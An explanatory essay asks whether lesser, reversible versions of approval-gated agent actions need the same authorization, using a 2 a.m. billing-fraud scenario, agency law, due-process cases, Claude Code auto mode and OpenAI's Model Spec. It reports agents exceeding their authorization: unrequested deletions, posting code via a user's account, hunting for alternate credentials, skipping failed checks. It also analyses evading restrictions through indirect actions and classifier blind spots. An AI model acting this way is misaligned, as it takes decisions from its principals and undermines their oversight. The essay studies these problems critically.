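# Should provisional or reversible versions of restricted actions need the same authorization?

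## The question and a working example

An AI agent is software, usually running on a large language model, that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, for example by sending email, editing files, issuing refunds or changing a company's records. People who deploy agents tend to let them do most of this on their own but require a person's approval for a few actions. Many of those actions have a lesser form that the agent could take instead, such as suspending an account rather than closing it, or archiving mail rather than deleting it. If an instruction restricts only the full action, it is unclear whether the lesser one needs the same approval, a lighter approval, or a separate permission.

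### Agents, principals and gated actions

The terms "agent" and "principal" come from the law of agency, where the agent is a person. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, quote the American Law Institute's definition, under which the agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control" and both consent to the arrangement. When the agent is an AI system, the principal is the person or organisation it acts for and whose approval counts. Other people can have a stake in what the agent does without being principals. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how the AI company Anthropic's Claude models should behave, distinguishes those whose instructions Claude should give weight to from those whose interests it should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation.

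An agent's credentials usually let it do more than it has permission to do. Zhang and colleagues note that the ability to delete files in a workspace does not grant permission to delete them. Conventional software enforces this boundary in code by giving each role a list of allowed operations, but a language-model agent receives much of its authority in ordinary language, which is ambiguous. In their opening example, Emily asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily checks and finds that nothing important is gone. Both the archiving and the deleting are still out-of-authorization actions, meaning actions outside what the principal permitted, whether or not they do harm.

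A gated action is one that the agent may take only after a named person or process approves it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, recommends gates before irreversible actions such as sending emails, deleting files and making purchases. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe the usual setup, in which deny rules block some actions outright, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and the rest go to a human. Designers sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do. They do not gate everything, because people who face too many prompts develop approval fatigue and start clicking "approve" by reflex.

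### A billing agent at 2 a.m.

Suppose a subscription software company uses an agent to handle billing. The agent answers payment queries, issues refunds and keeps the accounts in order, but the manager has told it to get her approval before closing any account. At 2 a.m. it finds signs of fraud on one account: a login from another country, a new card on file, and several requests for refunds to that card. The manager is asleep and starts work at nine. A genuine customer who is travelling and has just replaced a lost card could leave much the same trail. The agent has the credentials to take each of the following steps.

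| What the agent does | What changes before 9 a.m. | For whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closes the account | Service ends, scheduled payments stop, and the customer gets a closing notice | The customer and everyone who works through the account lose it, as does any intruder; the manager finds her decision already made |
| Suspends the account until morning | Nobody can log in, pay or collect a refund for seven hours | The suspension shuts out an intruder and a genuine customer alike |
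| Blocks only large refunds | Refunds above a set sum stop; everything else works | The company keeps the larger sums; a customer owed one waits; an intruder keeps the login and the small refunds |
| Prepares the closure for approval | A completed request sits in the manager's queue | The manager has less to do in the morning; nothing changes for the customer or for an intruder |
| Sends a message and waits | An alert reaches the manager's phone | The manager may wake up; the company or the customer bears any loss until she answers |

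Unlike the other steps, sending a message requests approval and does no part of the closing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists this as asynchronous approval, in which the agent pauses a task, notifies the person by email or chat, and resumes once approval arrives. The decision stays with whoever the manager assigned it to. But activity on the account can continue during the wait, and it can do more harm than a mistaken suspension would.

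Much of the effect of the stronger options falls on the customer, who is not the agent's principal. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which proposes ways of documenting what agents may do, recommends that permissions name the people affected as well as the resources, since access to a shared calendar does not imply authority to cancel another person's meeting. The manager's instruction names only an action, not how long a customer may go without service while the manager sleeps.

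Real designs leave similar gaps. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposed control system for companies that run many agents, lists "permanently blocking a bank account" as an example of an action that should wait for a human. It adds that requiring approval for such actions lets agents perform low-risk and reversible operations on their own. A block until morning is temporary, but it may not be low-risk for a customer who has to pay wages at six, and the example does not make clear whether such a block would need approval.

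### Four kinds of provisional version

A provisional version is any lesser form of an action that requires authorization. A version can be provisional in four ways, and a single step can combine several of them.

A temporary version expires by itself. If the agent suspends the account until 9 a.m., access returns then even if the manager is ill and everyone else forgets to restore it. Courts similarly use temporary orders to preserve the status quo until the final decision. In the billing case, people could disagree about whether the status quo is an account the customer can use or a balance that nobody has drained.

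A reversible version lasts until someone undoes it. If nobody lifts a suspension with no end time, the customer is no better off than after a closure. Calling an action reversible is therefore of little use without specifying who can undo its effects, what that would take and how long it would take. An *effect* is a change in the world, as distinct from the command that causes it. The command to suspend takes a moment, while its effects include a payment that fails at six. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone must have recorded that state in full, the party acting must already be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Anything short of restoration is at best compensation, a second action that makes up for an effect without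 bringing back the earlier state. For example, a credit on the customer's next invoice compensates for a lost night's service but does not restore it. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an action open to compensation can still affect people before the compensation arrives. They also treat reversibility and authorization as separate matters. Permission to use a tool does not show that anyone can undo a mistake made with it, and they do not offer reversibility as a replacement for authorization.

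A partial version does only part of the restricted action. Blocking large refunds, for example, stops one of the many things a closure would stop. Partial steps don't have to be temporary or reversible. If an agent that isn't allowed to delete an archive deletes one of its ten folders, it has permanently done part of what it was forbidden to do.

A preparatory version stops before the commit, the point after which the system can no longer withhold an effect. Drafts, dry runs and staged changes are examples. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a plan mode in which, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a proposal, but ordinarily cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), an account of a platform for scientific computing, describes a similar setting called "assist", in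 which the agent only answers questions and proposes changes, and the user applies them. At the next setting, "approve", the agent applies changes itself but must get approval before it submits any workflow. A step is preparatory only while its effects stay inside the draft. If filling in the closure form automatically emails the customer a warning, the agent has already affected the customer.

The combinations matter because each kind addresses a different worry. A block on large refunds that ends at nine, and that the manager can lift earlier, is partial, temporary and reversible. Covering only large refunds limits how much the customer loses, the end time limits how long the loss lasts, and the manager can correct a mistake as soon as she learns of it by lifting the block. People might still call the block provisional if it lacked one of these features.

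### What "the same authorization" can mean

Two people who agree that suspending an account needs "the same authorization" as closing it may have different things in mind.

"The same authorization" may mean the same approver. In that case, the manager herself has to agree to the suspension, and a night-shift colleague cannot agree in her place. This settles who decides, but not how good the reasons must be.

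They may mean equally strong grounds, so that an agent needs as much evidence of fraud to suspend an account as to close it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a standard under which the grounds do vary with reversibility. In their running example, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the search displays one matching reservation but counts two. The agent may cancel if it has seen that only one reservation fits or if the user has said which one is meant. It may also cancel and then disclose the doubt, provided the user can still undo the cancellation. So a doubt that would rule out a final cancellation need not rule out one that the user can reverse in time. However, this user has asked for the cancellation, while nobody has asked the billing agent to close or suspend anything. The standard therefore bears on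 how sure the billing agent must be but does not supply the missing request.

Or they may mean coverage, that the rule about closing also applies to suspending. Coverage is easier to settle once an approval exists. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that several tool calls may carry out one decision the user approved, and that a new call within that decision's scope need not prompt a new request. If the manager approves the closure at nine, the agent can suspend the account as the first step of closing it without asking again. At 2 a.m. she has approved nothing, and the dispute is over whether "closing" in her restriction means only the final act or anything that takes the account away from the customer. For human agents, a comment in the American Law Institute's 1958 restatement of agency law, quoted by Zhao and colleagues, says that an agent who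 "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction is ordinarily not authorized to act on it.

In practice, a suspension and a closure can need the same authorization in one sense but not in another. A company might let a night supervisor approve suspensions but require the same evidence as for a closure, which changes the approver but not the grounds. Another might apply the same rule to both, requiring the manager's approval, but expect her to suspend an account on weaker grounds, such as a suspicion that would never persuade her to close it.

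### A standing rule and a refusal

The manager's instruction to ask before closing an account is a standing rule that reserves for her a decision she has not yet made. If she had looked at this account the previous evening and written "do not close it", the agent would face a refusal, which is a decision about this particular account.

Working systems distinguish holding an action for approval from refusing it. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a guide to Claude Code's settings, describes an "ask" rule, which brings up a prompt before the action, and a "deny" rule, which blocks the action whatever the user says afterwards. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a control layer between agents and the systems they act on, which can permit, defer or deny a proposed action. Denial ends the attempt, while deferral is a waiting state that an approval, a rejection, a timeout or new information can resolve.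 The system records an approval and then evaluates the deferred action again before releasing it, so a closure approved at nine can still fail if the policy or the recorded facts have changed.

A manager who doesn't respond has neither approved nor refused the request. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, when a request times out, the system either terminates the action or keeps it on hold, as the organisation chooses. The closure therefore can't go ahead while the manager is asleep, but this rule doesn't settle whether the suspension needs the same authorization.

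Under the standing rule, a suspension until morning holds the account until the manager can decide, and she may be glad of it. But if she has already said "do not close it", the same suspension gives the agent, for seven hours, part of what she refused. Her reasons would matter. If she refused because the customer is valuable and easily offended, a suspension would offend the customer in the same way. If she refused because closing an account destroys records that investigators need, a suspension might be exactly what she wants, but she gave no reason, so the agent would be guessing.

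Refusals can also come with conditions, such as "do not close it until I have spoken to the customer". Under Anthropic's rule, a boundary that a user states in conversation holds until the user lifts it in a later message, even if Claude judges that the condition has been met. A billing agent that found a note of a call between the manager and the customer would therefore still have to wait for the manager's word. A broad assignment would not authorize the closure either. In Anthropic's example, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a codebase. By the same reasoning, a manager who tells her agent to keep fraud down has not told it to close anyone's account.

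### Three views

Few authors address provisional versions directly. More often, a system's approval rules imply an answer. One view is that a provisional version needs the same approval as the restricted action, so the billing agent must leave the account alone until the manager replies. Another is that a reversible version needs less approval, so the agent may suspend the account and tell her in the morning. The third is that a provisional version needs its own permission, so the agent may suspend the account only if the manager has given it permission to suspend, whatever she has decided about closing.

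## What the rules for current AI agents say

Two kinds of published rules are relevant to the billing agent. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company's models should behave, and the companies train their models to follow them. Products such as Claude Code also have permission rules, which software applies to each action regardless of what the model has decided. The behaviour documents cover many more situations, but they describe intended behaviour. Askell and Carlsmith admit that Claude may not always follow its constitution. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI similarly admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

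### Anthropic's constitution

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgment to fixed rules. They think firm rules make most sense when mistakes are very costly, individual judgment may be unreliable, or flexibility would encourage manipulation. Under this approach, whether Claude may suspend an account depends largely on how it should interpret the manager's instruction about closing an account.

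Claude should interpret what people want "neither too literally nor too liberally". If a user asks for help with the flow of an essay, for instance, Claude should not rewrite its argument. In the billing case, an agent that took "closing" to mean only the final command would probably be too literal, since the manager presumably cares about what happens to the customer. An agent that treated her worry about fraud as authority to act against customers would be too liberal.

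In another of their examples, which is closer to the 2 a.m. problem, a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug and Claude notices others. Because the programmer wants working code, Claude should point out the other bugs, "but not necessarily fix" them. By analogy, the billing agent should tell the manager about the suspected fraud and let her decide what to do about it. The analogy is weakest on timing, because a series of fraudulent refunds, unlike most bugs, may need to be stopped before morning.

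Operators, Anthropic's term for companies that build services on Claude, do not have to explain their restrictions. Askell and Carlsmith imagine an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather with customers. A new employee given that instruction would assume the airline had a reason, perhaps to avoid seeming to predict delays, and would comply. Claude should do the same when a legitimate business reason is plausible. The billing agent should therefore obey the rule about closing accounts even if nobody has told it the reason.

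The scope of an unexplained rule is harder to determine. As with an unexplained refusal, the agent would have to guess whether the manager's reasons also cover a suspension. Claude should ask when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous, but it can't do so here because the manager is asleep.

Under the constitution, Claude should also be wary of new permissions in an unverified message supposedly from the operator, but it can more readily follow an instruction in such a message to be careful. This rule is sensible for a chatbot because the cautious response is usually easy to identify. A suspension, however, protects the company's money but is drastic for a customer who has done nothing wrong, so the agent would have to decide whose risk counts before applying the rule.

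The constitution also says that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe. If Anthropic tells Claude to pause or stop, Claude should comply and voice any disagreement, partly because this "null action" is rarely harmful. That passage is about obeying an instruction to stop. It gives the billing agent a reason to lift a suspension when the manager tells it to, but much less guidance about whether to impose one while she is silent.

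### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI gives every instruction in the Model Spec a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule in conversation. A user-level rule applies unless a user or developer explicitly sets it aside, and context alone can override a guideline. In the billing case, the software company is the developer because it wrote the agent's instructions.

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) warned that some tool calls have side effects that are "difficult or impossible to reverse", such as sending an email or deleting a file, and told the model to take "extra care" with them. Taking care is not the same as getting approval, and a suspension that the manager can lift with a click is not obviously difficult to reverse. The same version told the model to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model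 Spec* describes a broader expectation that agents will fill in details missing from their instructions "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

OpenAI gave the Model Spec a new structure on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Several of the new provisions are relevant to provisional action.

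One rule concerns side effects. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), an article from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, compares the new text of OpenAI's Model Spec with the August 18 version. Under the new text, GPT needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user well beyond what the request implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms accept. The need for permission therefore depends on how heavy the effect is and who bears it. An effect might be lighter if someone can undo it later, but reversibility would not by itself remove the need for permission.

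Whether the suspension passes the test depends on the industry. Bank customers are used to having a card frozen on suspicion, so a short freeze might fall within the norms of banking. Customers of a subscription software company may not expect this, and one who cannot run payroll at six could reasonably say the company had gone too far.

OpenAI also changed who can waive this rule, moving the principle on side effects from root level, where it stood in August, to user level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the demotion, though he reports that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, found no functional change given what users could already do. On its face, the new level lets the billing company tell its agent in advance that it accepts such side effects. The customer, who would bear them, has no part in that decision and would have to rely on the Spec's other limits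 on harm.

It is also unclear whether the suspension counts as a side effect at all. If the agent's task is to keep accounts in order, it could treat the suspension as a direct effect of that work. Mowshowitz sees a related problem in a new root-level rule that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a test. He argues that OpenAI should have written "all the effects", since the direct effects are just as real.

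Another root-level addition requires GPT to support human oversight. According to 日本時事新聞, GPT must cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, pause or stop it, and may not evade monitoring directly or indirectly. Its judgment can be wrong even when it is confident, and does not override the legitimate decisions of the people responsible. Mowshowitz adds that GPT should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

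A suspension could be an indirect action of this kind. If the agent suspends the account because closing it would require approval and a suspension keeps the customer out just as well, it has got around the manager's restriction. If it suspends the account so that the money is still there when she decides, it is harder to say that it has got around the restriction. The command is identical in both cases, and the manager may have only the agent's explanation of why it acted.

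The new Spec is firmer about an agent defending its action by arguing that the manager would surely have agreed. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI allows GPT to raise considerations that might change a user's mind, but not to treat its prediction of what the user will decide "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI applies the same approach to developers' instructions. So even a very good prediction that the manager would approve a suspension doesn't count as her approval, although the passage leaves room for an agent to act on authority it already has.

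KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news article, describes an example from the new Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying when the recipient's bank details have changed. The agent acts within its existing authority because it holds back its own payment and does nothing to the recipient's account. The billing agent, which issues refunds itself, could likewise hold any refund to the new card until the manager replies. A customer with a genuine claim would wait a few hours for the money but could still log in and use the service. This would protect the company from the most obvious loss without the agent taking any new power over the account.

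### How auto mode decides

Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. Its auto mode leaves most of these decisions to software, because users approve nearly all the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and settings guide describe the following sequence.

1. Explicit "deny" and "ask" rules apply first.
2. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without further review. So do most commands that the user has allowed by a narrow rule.
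3. Edits to files inside the project directory also run without further review.
4. A classifier, which is a separate language model, judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The third step is the closest these rules come to a lighter requirement for reversible actions. Anthropic says it lets edits inside the project through because they are "reviewable via version control", the system that records successive versions of a codebase. Reviewable is a weaker claim than reversible. The user can compare the edited file with the last recorded version, but version control cannot restore changes she had made since then without recording them. The files also belong to the project she asked the agent to work on, and an edit usually affects nobody else until someone shares it. Suspending a customer affects that customer at once, so the reasons for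 letting edits through do not apply to the billing agent merely because the manager can lift the suspension.

In a comparable system, the classifier would check a suspension. Under the rule order Anthropic gives, some blocks are absolute, while others don't apply if there is a listed exception or if a message from the user "directly and specifically describes the exact action". In short, the classifier blocks "anything irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment", so an action can be blocked even if it is easy to undo.

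Anthropic's default block rules cover some actions that can be undone. They include disabling logs, changing the agent's own permissions, and installing an SSH key, which gives its holder continuing access to a machine. An administrator can turn logging back on, restore the old permissions and remove the key, but Anthropic blocks these steps because they make a system harder to monitor or defend while they are in effect. It also blocks "modifying shared resources or jobs the agent didn't create", which is perhaps the closest match to suspending a customer's account.

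Anthropic has since relaxed one of these rules. Its engineering post listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch as a blocked action because it bypasses review. Under the newer settings guide, auto mode allows pushes to any branch of the repository the user is working in, including the default branch. It still blocks force pushes and pushes that contain secrets, and it evaluates pushes to branches named as releases separately. An ordinary push is no easier to undo than before. The change concerns what Anthropic assumes users will accept by default, which can differ between companies.

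Anthropic has a strict rule on consent, which treats anything the agent decides to do without being asked as "unauthorized until the user says otherwise". In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this, because the user had not identified that job and it might have belonged to someone else. The billing agent has even less basis for acting, since nobody has asked it to suspend anything. Even an instruction to close the account would not, on a strict reading, describe "the exact action" of suspending it.

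But an agent can take an unauthorized action if no block rule covers it, even if the action was entirely the agent's idea. In the order Anthropic describes, the user's intent matters when a block rule already applies, and it serves to lift the block. The built-in rules deal mainly with code and computing infrastructure, so a company that wanted to cover suspensions reliably would have to write its own rule. It could do so in plain English, because the classifier reads its rules as prose.

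The classifier might apply the manager's existing rule about closing accounts to a suspension, but an "ask" rule that matched only the command to close an account would not. An "ask" rule matches the text of a command, and Anthropic warns that a rule covering commands that begin with "git push" misses a push written in a slightly different form. The classifier is supposed to judge an action's real-world impact, however the agent has phrased or packaged it, and until nine, suspending the account does much the same thing to the customer as closing it.

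The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. If the agent wrote that it would restore access in the morning, the classifier would not see that promise. It would see an end time of 9 a.m. written into the command, which gives a suspension with a built-in end time an advantage over one that the agent merely intends to lift.

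Anthropic reports that the classifier still misses some actions that go beyond what the user authorized, usually because it treats an earlier approval as broader than it was. For example, the user may have agreed to a similar action but not to this one. If the manager approved a suspension last week, the classifier could wrongly treat that as approval for tonight's.

### A safer path or a way around

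When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to respect the denial honestly: "find a safer path, don't try to route around the block". Anthropic wants Claude to keep working because the classifier sometimes blocks harmless actions, and stopping each time would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was designed to remove. Under this instruction, some alternatives to a blocked action are acceptable and others are evasions. Anthropic does not define the difference, and a provisional version of the blocked action could be either.

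Its incident log contains some clear evasions. One agent met an authentication error and searched configuration files for other credentials that might work. Another tried to deploy software, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with a setting that skipped the check. Both agents were still pursuing the blocked result. They could have respected the obstacle by asking for a credential or fixing whatever had made the check fail.

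This suggests asking whether the alternative achieves the same result in another way. For a suspension, the answer depends on the period considered. Over a month, a suspension that ends at nine is very different from a closure, but during the night it denies the customer almost everything a closure would.

A more useful question may be whether the alternative removes the reasons for the block. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. Anthropic's reasons for blocking this were that the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and destructive, and the user may have meant only the branches on her own machine. Moving the shared branches to an archive would have dealt with the irreversibility, but the agent would still have been acting on branches that the user may never have meant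 it to touch. Listing the branches and asking which ones to remove would have addressed all of these reasons.

The billing case also depends on why the classifier blocked the closure. If it did so because nobody could restore the account afterwards, a suspension with a fixed end would be a safer path. If it did so because the manager had authorized no action against this customer, the suspension would be unauthorized too. Where both reasons apply, making the action reversible addresses only the first. So the agent needs to know why it was stopped, and a short label on the denial may not be enough.

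OpenAI's wording avoids part of this difficulty. As Mowshowitz summarises it, GPT should seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives. If an agent offers a suspension, the manager can accept or reject it, whereas an agent that finds a safer path under Anthropic's instruction may take it without asking. The drawback of offering is that the agent again needs someone to be awake to respond.

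Anthropic also limits how many alternatives an agent can try. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the model and asks a person what to do. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process because there is no one to ask. A billing agent under the same limit might try to close the account, then suspend it, then block large refunds, treating each step as more modest than the last. If the classifier refused all three, an unattended agent would shut down before messaging the manager.

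## The view that a provisional version needs the same approval

On the strictest of the three views, if an action needs approval, so does every lesser version of it. The billing agent therefore has to leave the account alone while the manager is asleep.

The argument starts from what the manager kept for herself, which is the decision whether a customer loses the service. She presumably doesn't care which command the software runs. If the agent suspends the account at 2 a.m., she can lift the suspension at nine, but the customer will already have lost seven hours of service without her having any say.

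The suspension also changes her decision from whether to cut off a customer to whether to let a suspected fraudster back in. A manager who would have refused to suspend the account may hesitate to restore it, because any fraud that follows will look like her fault. She still has the final decision, but the agent has made her more likely to keep the customer suspended.

### Exceeding one's scope without doing harm

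Zhang and colleagues argue that staying within the assigned scope is the most basic duty in any agency relationship, and that an agent that exceeds its scope has failed whether or not harm follows. By that standard, a suspension outside the agent's scope is a failure even if it turns out not to harm the manager. In their inbox example, Emily had asked only for suggestions, but the agent made the choice for her. She could presumably return the archived threads to her inbox in seconds, but archiving them was as much a failure of delegation as the deletions were.

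They argue that such a failure matters because it weakens the user's sense of control, damages the trust that delegation depends on, and may leave the user to answer for what the agent did, especially at work. These are also consequences, though safety tests don't usually measure them, and the first two depend largely on the user finding out.

Zhang and colleagues built the same idea into their benchmark. Each task has an "authorization contract" that specifies the instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions fall outside it. They judge completion and authorization separately, so an agent can complete a task and still act out of authorization. Agents acted out of authorization in about a fifth of runs. In one task, a programmer asks an agent to diagnose an error and consult an online forum. The agent posts a reply through the programmer's account, including sensitive code,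 and then reports the correct fix. Even adding a reaction to the user's own pull request, a proposed change to a codebase, can exceed the assignment, although it does no ordinary harm.

None of this settles where the boundary of an assignment lies. Archiving was plainly outside Emily's request, but the billing agent has a broad assignment to keep the accounts in order, with one action excluded. If that assignment includes suspending accounts, the agent has not exceeded it by suspending one. Zhang and colleagues do not specifically discuss milder versions of actions that require approval, and anyone writing a contract for the billing case would first have to decide whether to list suspension as a forbidden action.

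### Actual authority in agency law

Agency law has a test for the boundary, but it applies to software only by analogy. Kleinberger's textbook on agency law (2011) states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense.

The test appears in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often consult. An agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes, in line with what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act that way. The agent must stay within that authority and obey the principal's lawful instructions.

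Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces the rule that an agent's authority extends beyond the literal words of an assignment to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, and someone whose job is to buy first-edition gaming books may sign the purchase contract. But if the seller is the principal's childhood bully and has slipped in a clause sending any claim over the bullying to arbitration, the agent has no authority to accept that clause. Even if it is part of the purchase contract, giving up a trial over unrelated conduct has nothing to do with buying books.

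Two features of the test favour the strict view. The agent must have the reasonable belief when it acts, so the manager's approval at nine does not show that the agent had authority at two. The belief must also fit what the manager has communicated, including her restriction as well as her general wish to keep the accounts in order. A human billing clerk with the same instructions would probably understand that the manager did not want customers cut off without her approval. If the clerk suspended a customer overnight and explained in the morning that suspending is not closing, the manager could fairly complain that the clerk had taken her words literally and ignored what she meant.

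The law is less strict about unclear instructions than the 1958 comment on conflicting interpretations might suggest. That comment is from the second restatement, which the American Law Institute describes as "completely superseded" by the third. Under the newer rule, an agent must follow any meaning it knows the principal attaches to an instruction. Otherwise, it must read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its duty to the principal. The text of the rule does not require an agent in doubt to ask.

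Agency law therefore supports the strict result in the billing case but not the strict view in general. The restriction covers suspension because a reasonable clerk would understand it that way. If the manager had explained that she was only worried about losing payment records, the same clerk could reasonably have concluded that the restriction did not cover suspension.

### Temporary seizures of property

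American courts have considered for decades whether a temporary loss requires the same protection as a permanent one. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a hearing. In the cases below, one private party got the state to seize or restrict another's property before any court had decided their dispute.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), Margarita Fuentes had bought a gas stove and later a stereo from Firestone on instalments, for about $500 plus more than $100 in finance charges. She had paid for over a year and owed about $200 when she fell out with the company over the servicing of the stove. Firestone sued to repossess both items and, before she had received a summons, filled in the blanks on a court form, which a clerk signed. Later that day a deputy sheriff and a Firestone agent took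 the stove and the stereo from her home. In a companion case from Pennsylvania, a deputy sheriff in a custody dispute with his former wife, Rosa Washington, had used the routine forms to obtain an order to seize their son's clothes, furniture and toys.

The seizures were provisional on paper. In Florida the sheriff had to keep the goods for three days, during which the buyer could recover them by posting a bond worth twice their value. Fuentes asserted that no buyer had done this in any of the 442 such cases in Dade County's small-claims courts in 1969.

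By four votes to three, the Court struck down both states' procedures because they gave people no chance to be heard before losing their possessions. It held that a "temporary, nonfinal deprivation of property" is still a deprivation. The length of the loss may affect what kind of hearing the state must offer, but people have a right to some hearing beforehand even when the loss is short. They had this right even if the seller might have won the hearing. The Court relied in part on *Bell v. Burson* (1971), which required a hearing before a state suspended a driver's licence. Suspending a licence is fairly similar to suspending an account.

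The majority allowed exceptions in unusual situations, such as the seizure of contaminated food, where an important public interest requires speed and a responsible official acts under a narrow law. Firestone's interest in its stove did not qualify. Justice White argued in dissent that the majority had exaggerated the danger. He said that sellers have little reason to invent defaults because they generally want their customers to keep paying, and that the bond protects a buyer against loss.

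White's approach prevailed two years later. In *Mitchell v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a New Orleans store's claim that Lawrence Mitchell owed $574.17 on a refrigerator, a range, a stereo and a washing machine. A judge ordered a court officer to take the goods, and nobody told Mitchell beforehand. The Court upheld the seizure by five votes to four, mainly for these reasons:

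- The store had its own legal interest in the goods. That interest would lapse if Mitchell transferred them, and advance notice might have prompted him to do so.
- The store had to swear to specific facts, and a judge had to authorize the seizure. In Florida a clerk had done so on the seller's bare assertion.
- Documents could usually establish the debt and the missed payments, so the risk of a mistake was low.
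- The store posted a bond of $1,125 to cover any damage to Mitchell, who could demand an immediate hearing at which the store had to prove its grounds.

Justice Powell, who voted with the majority, thought the decision partly overruled *Fuentes*. Justice Stewart, who had written *Fuentes*, saw no meaningful difference between the two procedures. He argued that an official who hears only one side, whether a judge or a clerk, can do little more than check that the paperwork is complete.

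However, the U.S. Supreme Court still relied on *Fuentes* in *North Georgia Finishing v. Di-Chem* (1975) to strike down a Georgia procedure that had frozen a company's bank account without providing for an early hearing.

In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the loss was partial as well as temporary. John DiGiovanni was preparing to sue Brian Doehr for assault and asked for a $75,000 attachment on Doehr's home, a legal claim that would keep the property available to pay any damages. He supported the request with five one-sentence paragraphs. A judge approved the attachment, and Doehr learned of it only after the sheriff had carried it out.

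Doehr could stay in his house under the attachment, but an attachment makes a home harder to sell, damages the owner's credit rating and can put an existing mortgage into technical default. The Court held that "temporary or partial impairments" of this kind are enough to require due process. A later hearing could remove the attachment but could not make up for the harm done in the meantime. A judge had approved the attachment, but the procedure was still inadequate because the judge had heard only DiGiovanni's account of the fight. The Court added that DiGiovanni might have had grounds for an attachment without notice if he had shown that Doehr was about to sell or mortgage the house.

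These decisions limit the actions of states rather than software companies. They also protect the person who stands to lose property, whereas the manager's approval requirement protects her authority to decide and gives the customer no hearing. But they undermine one argument for letting the agent act alone. A temporary or partial loss is still a loss to the person who bears it, so a rule about that loss still applies even if someone intends to reverse it.

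These cases give less support to the claim that a provisional version needs the *same* approval. The Court let the form of the safeguard vary with the severity of the loss, and in *Mitchell* it allowed the hearing to take place after the seizure. It was much less willing to let the party who wanted the seizure decide whether it should happen. By the same reasoning, a night supervisor in the billing case could approve a suspension on the manager's behalf, perhaps on weaker evidence than a closure would need, but the agent could not approve its own request.

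The agent's evidence is also closer to DiGiovanni's than to the store's. Account records can show a foreign login and a new card, as a ledger can show missed payments, but they cannot show whether the customer is on holiday, and nobody has asked.

### Who decides what counts as closing

If only the "real" action needs approval, someone has to decide whether a particular step counts as the real action. At 2 a.m. that is the agent, which also chooses and describes the step. It could call the suspension a security hold, and if the manager had not replied by nine, it could extend the hold and call that temporary too. The approval requirement would then apply only when the agent decided it did. The manager also could not predict what she would find in the morning, and she gave the instruction largely because she cannot watch the agent all night.

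A similar worry led the U.S. Supreme Court in *Fuentes* to discount the seller's bond. Posting a bond shows that a seller believes in his claim, but the Court observed that people in a dispute are often firmly convinced and wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the billing agent has no money at stake, but an agent can misjudge its authority without a financial motive. Zhang and colleagues used 44 documented cases and earlier research to list circumstances that lead agents to exceed their authority. These include instructions with unclear scope and permitted routes that take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The billing agent faces both problems, because "closing" is vague and waiting for the manager is inconvenient.

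The strict view does not remove the agent's discretion, because the agent still has to decide whether a step is a lesser form of closing. Someone could describe emailing the customer about the foreign login, or declining a single refund, as the start of a closure, and the agent must decide whether that description fits. Under the strict view, the agent should ask whenever it is unsure. It will sometimes waste the manager's time, but it will seldom take her decision from her. That is a good trade when waiting does little harm, but a worse one when an intruder may be collecting refunds in the meantime.

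### Drafts, backups and holds

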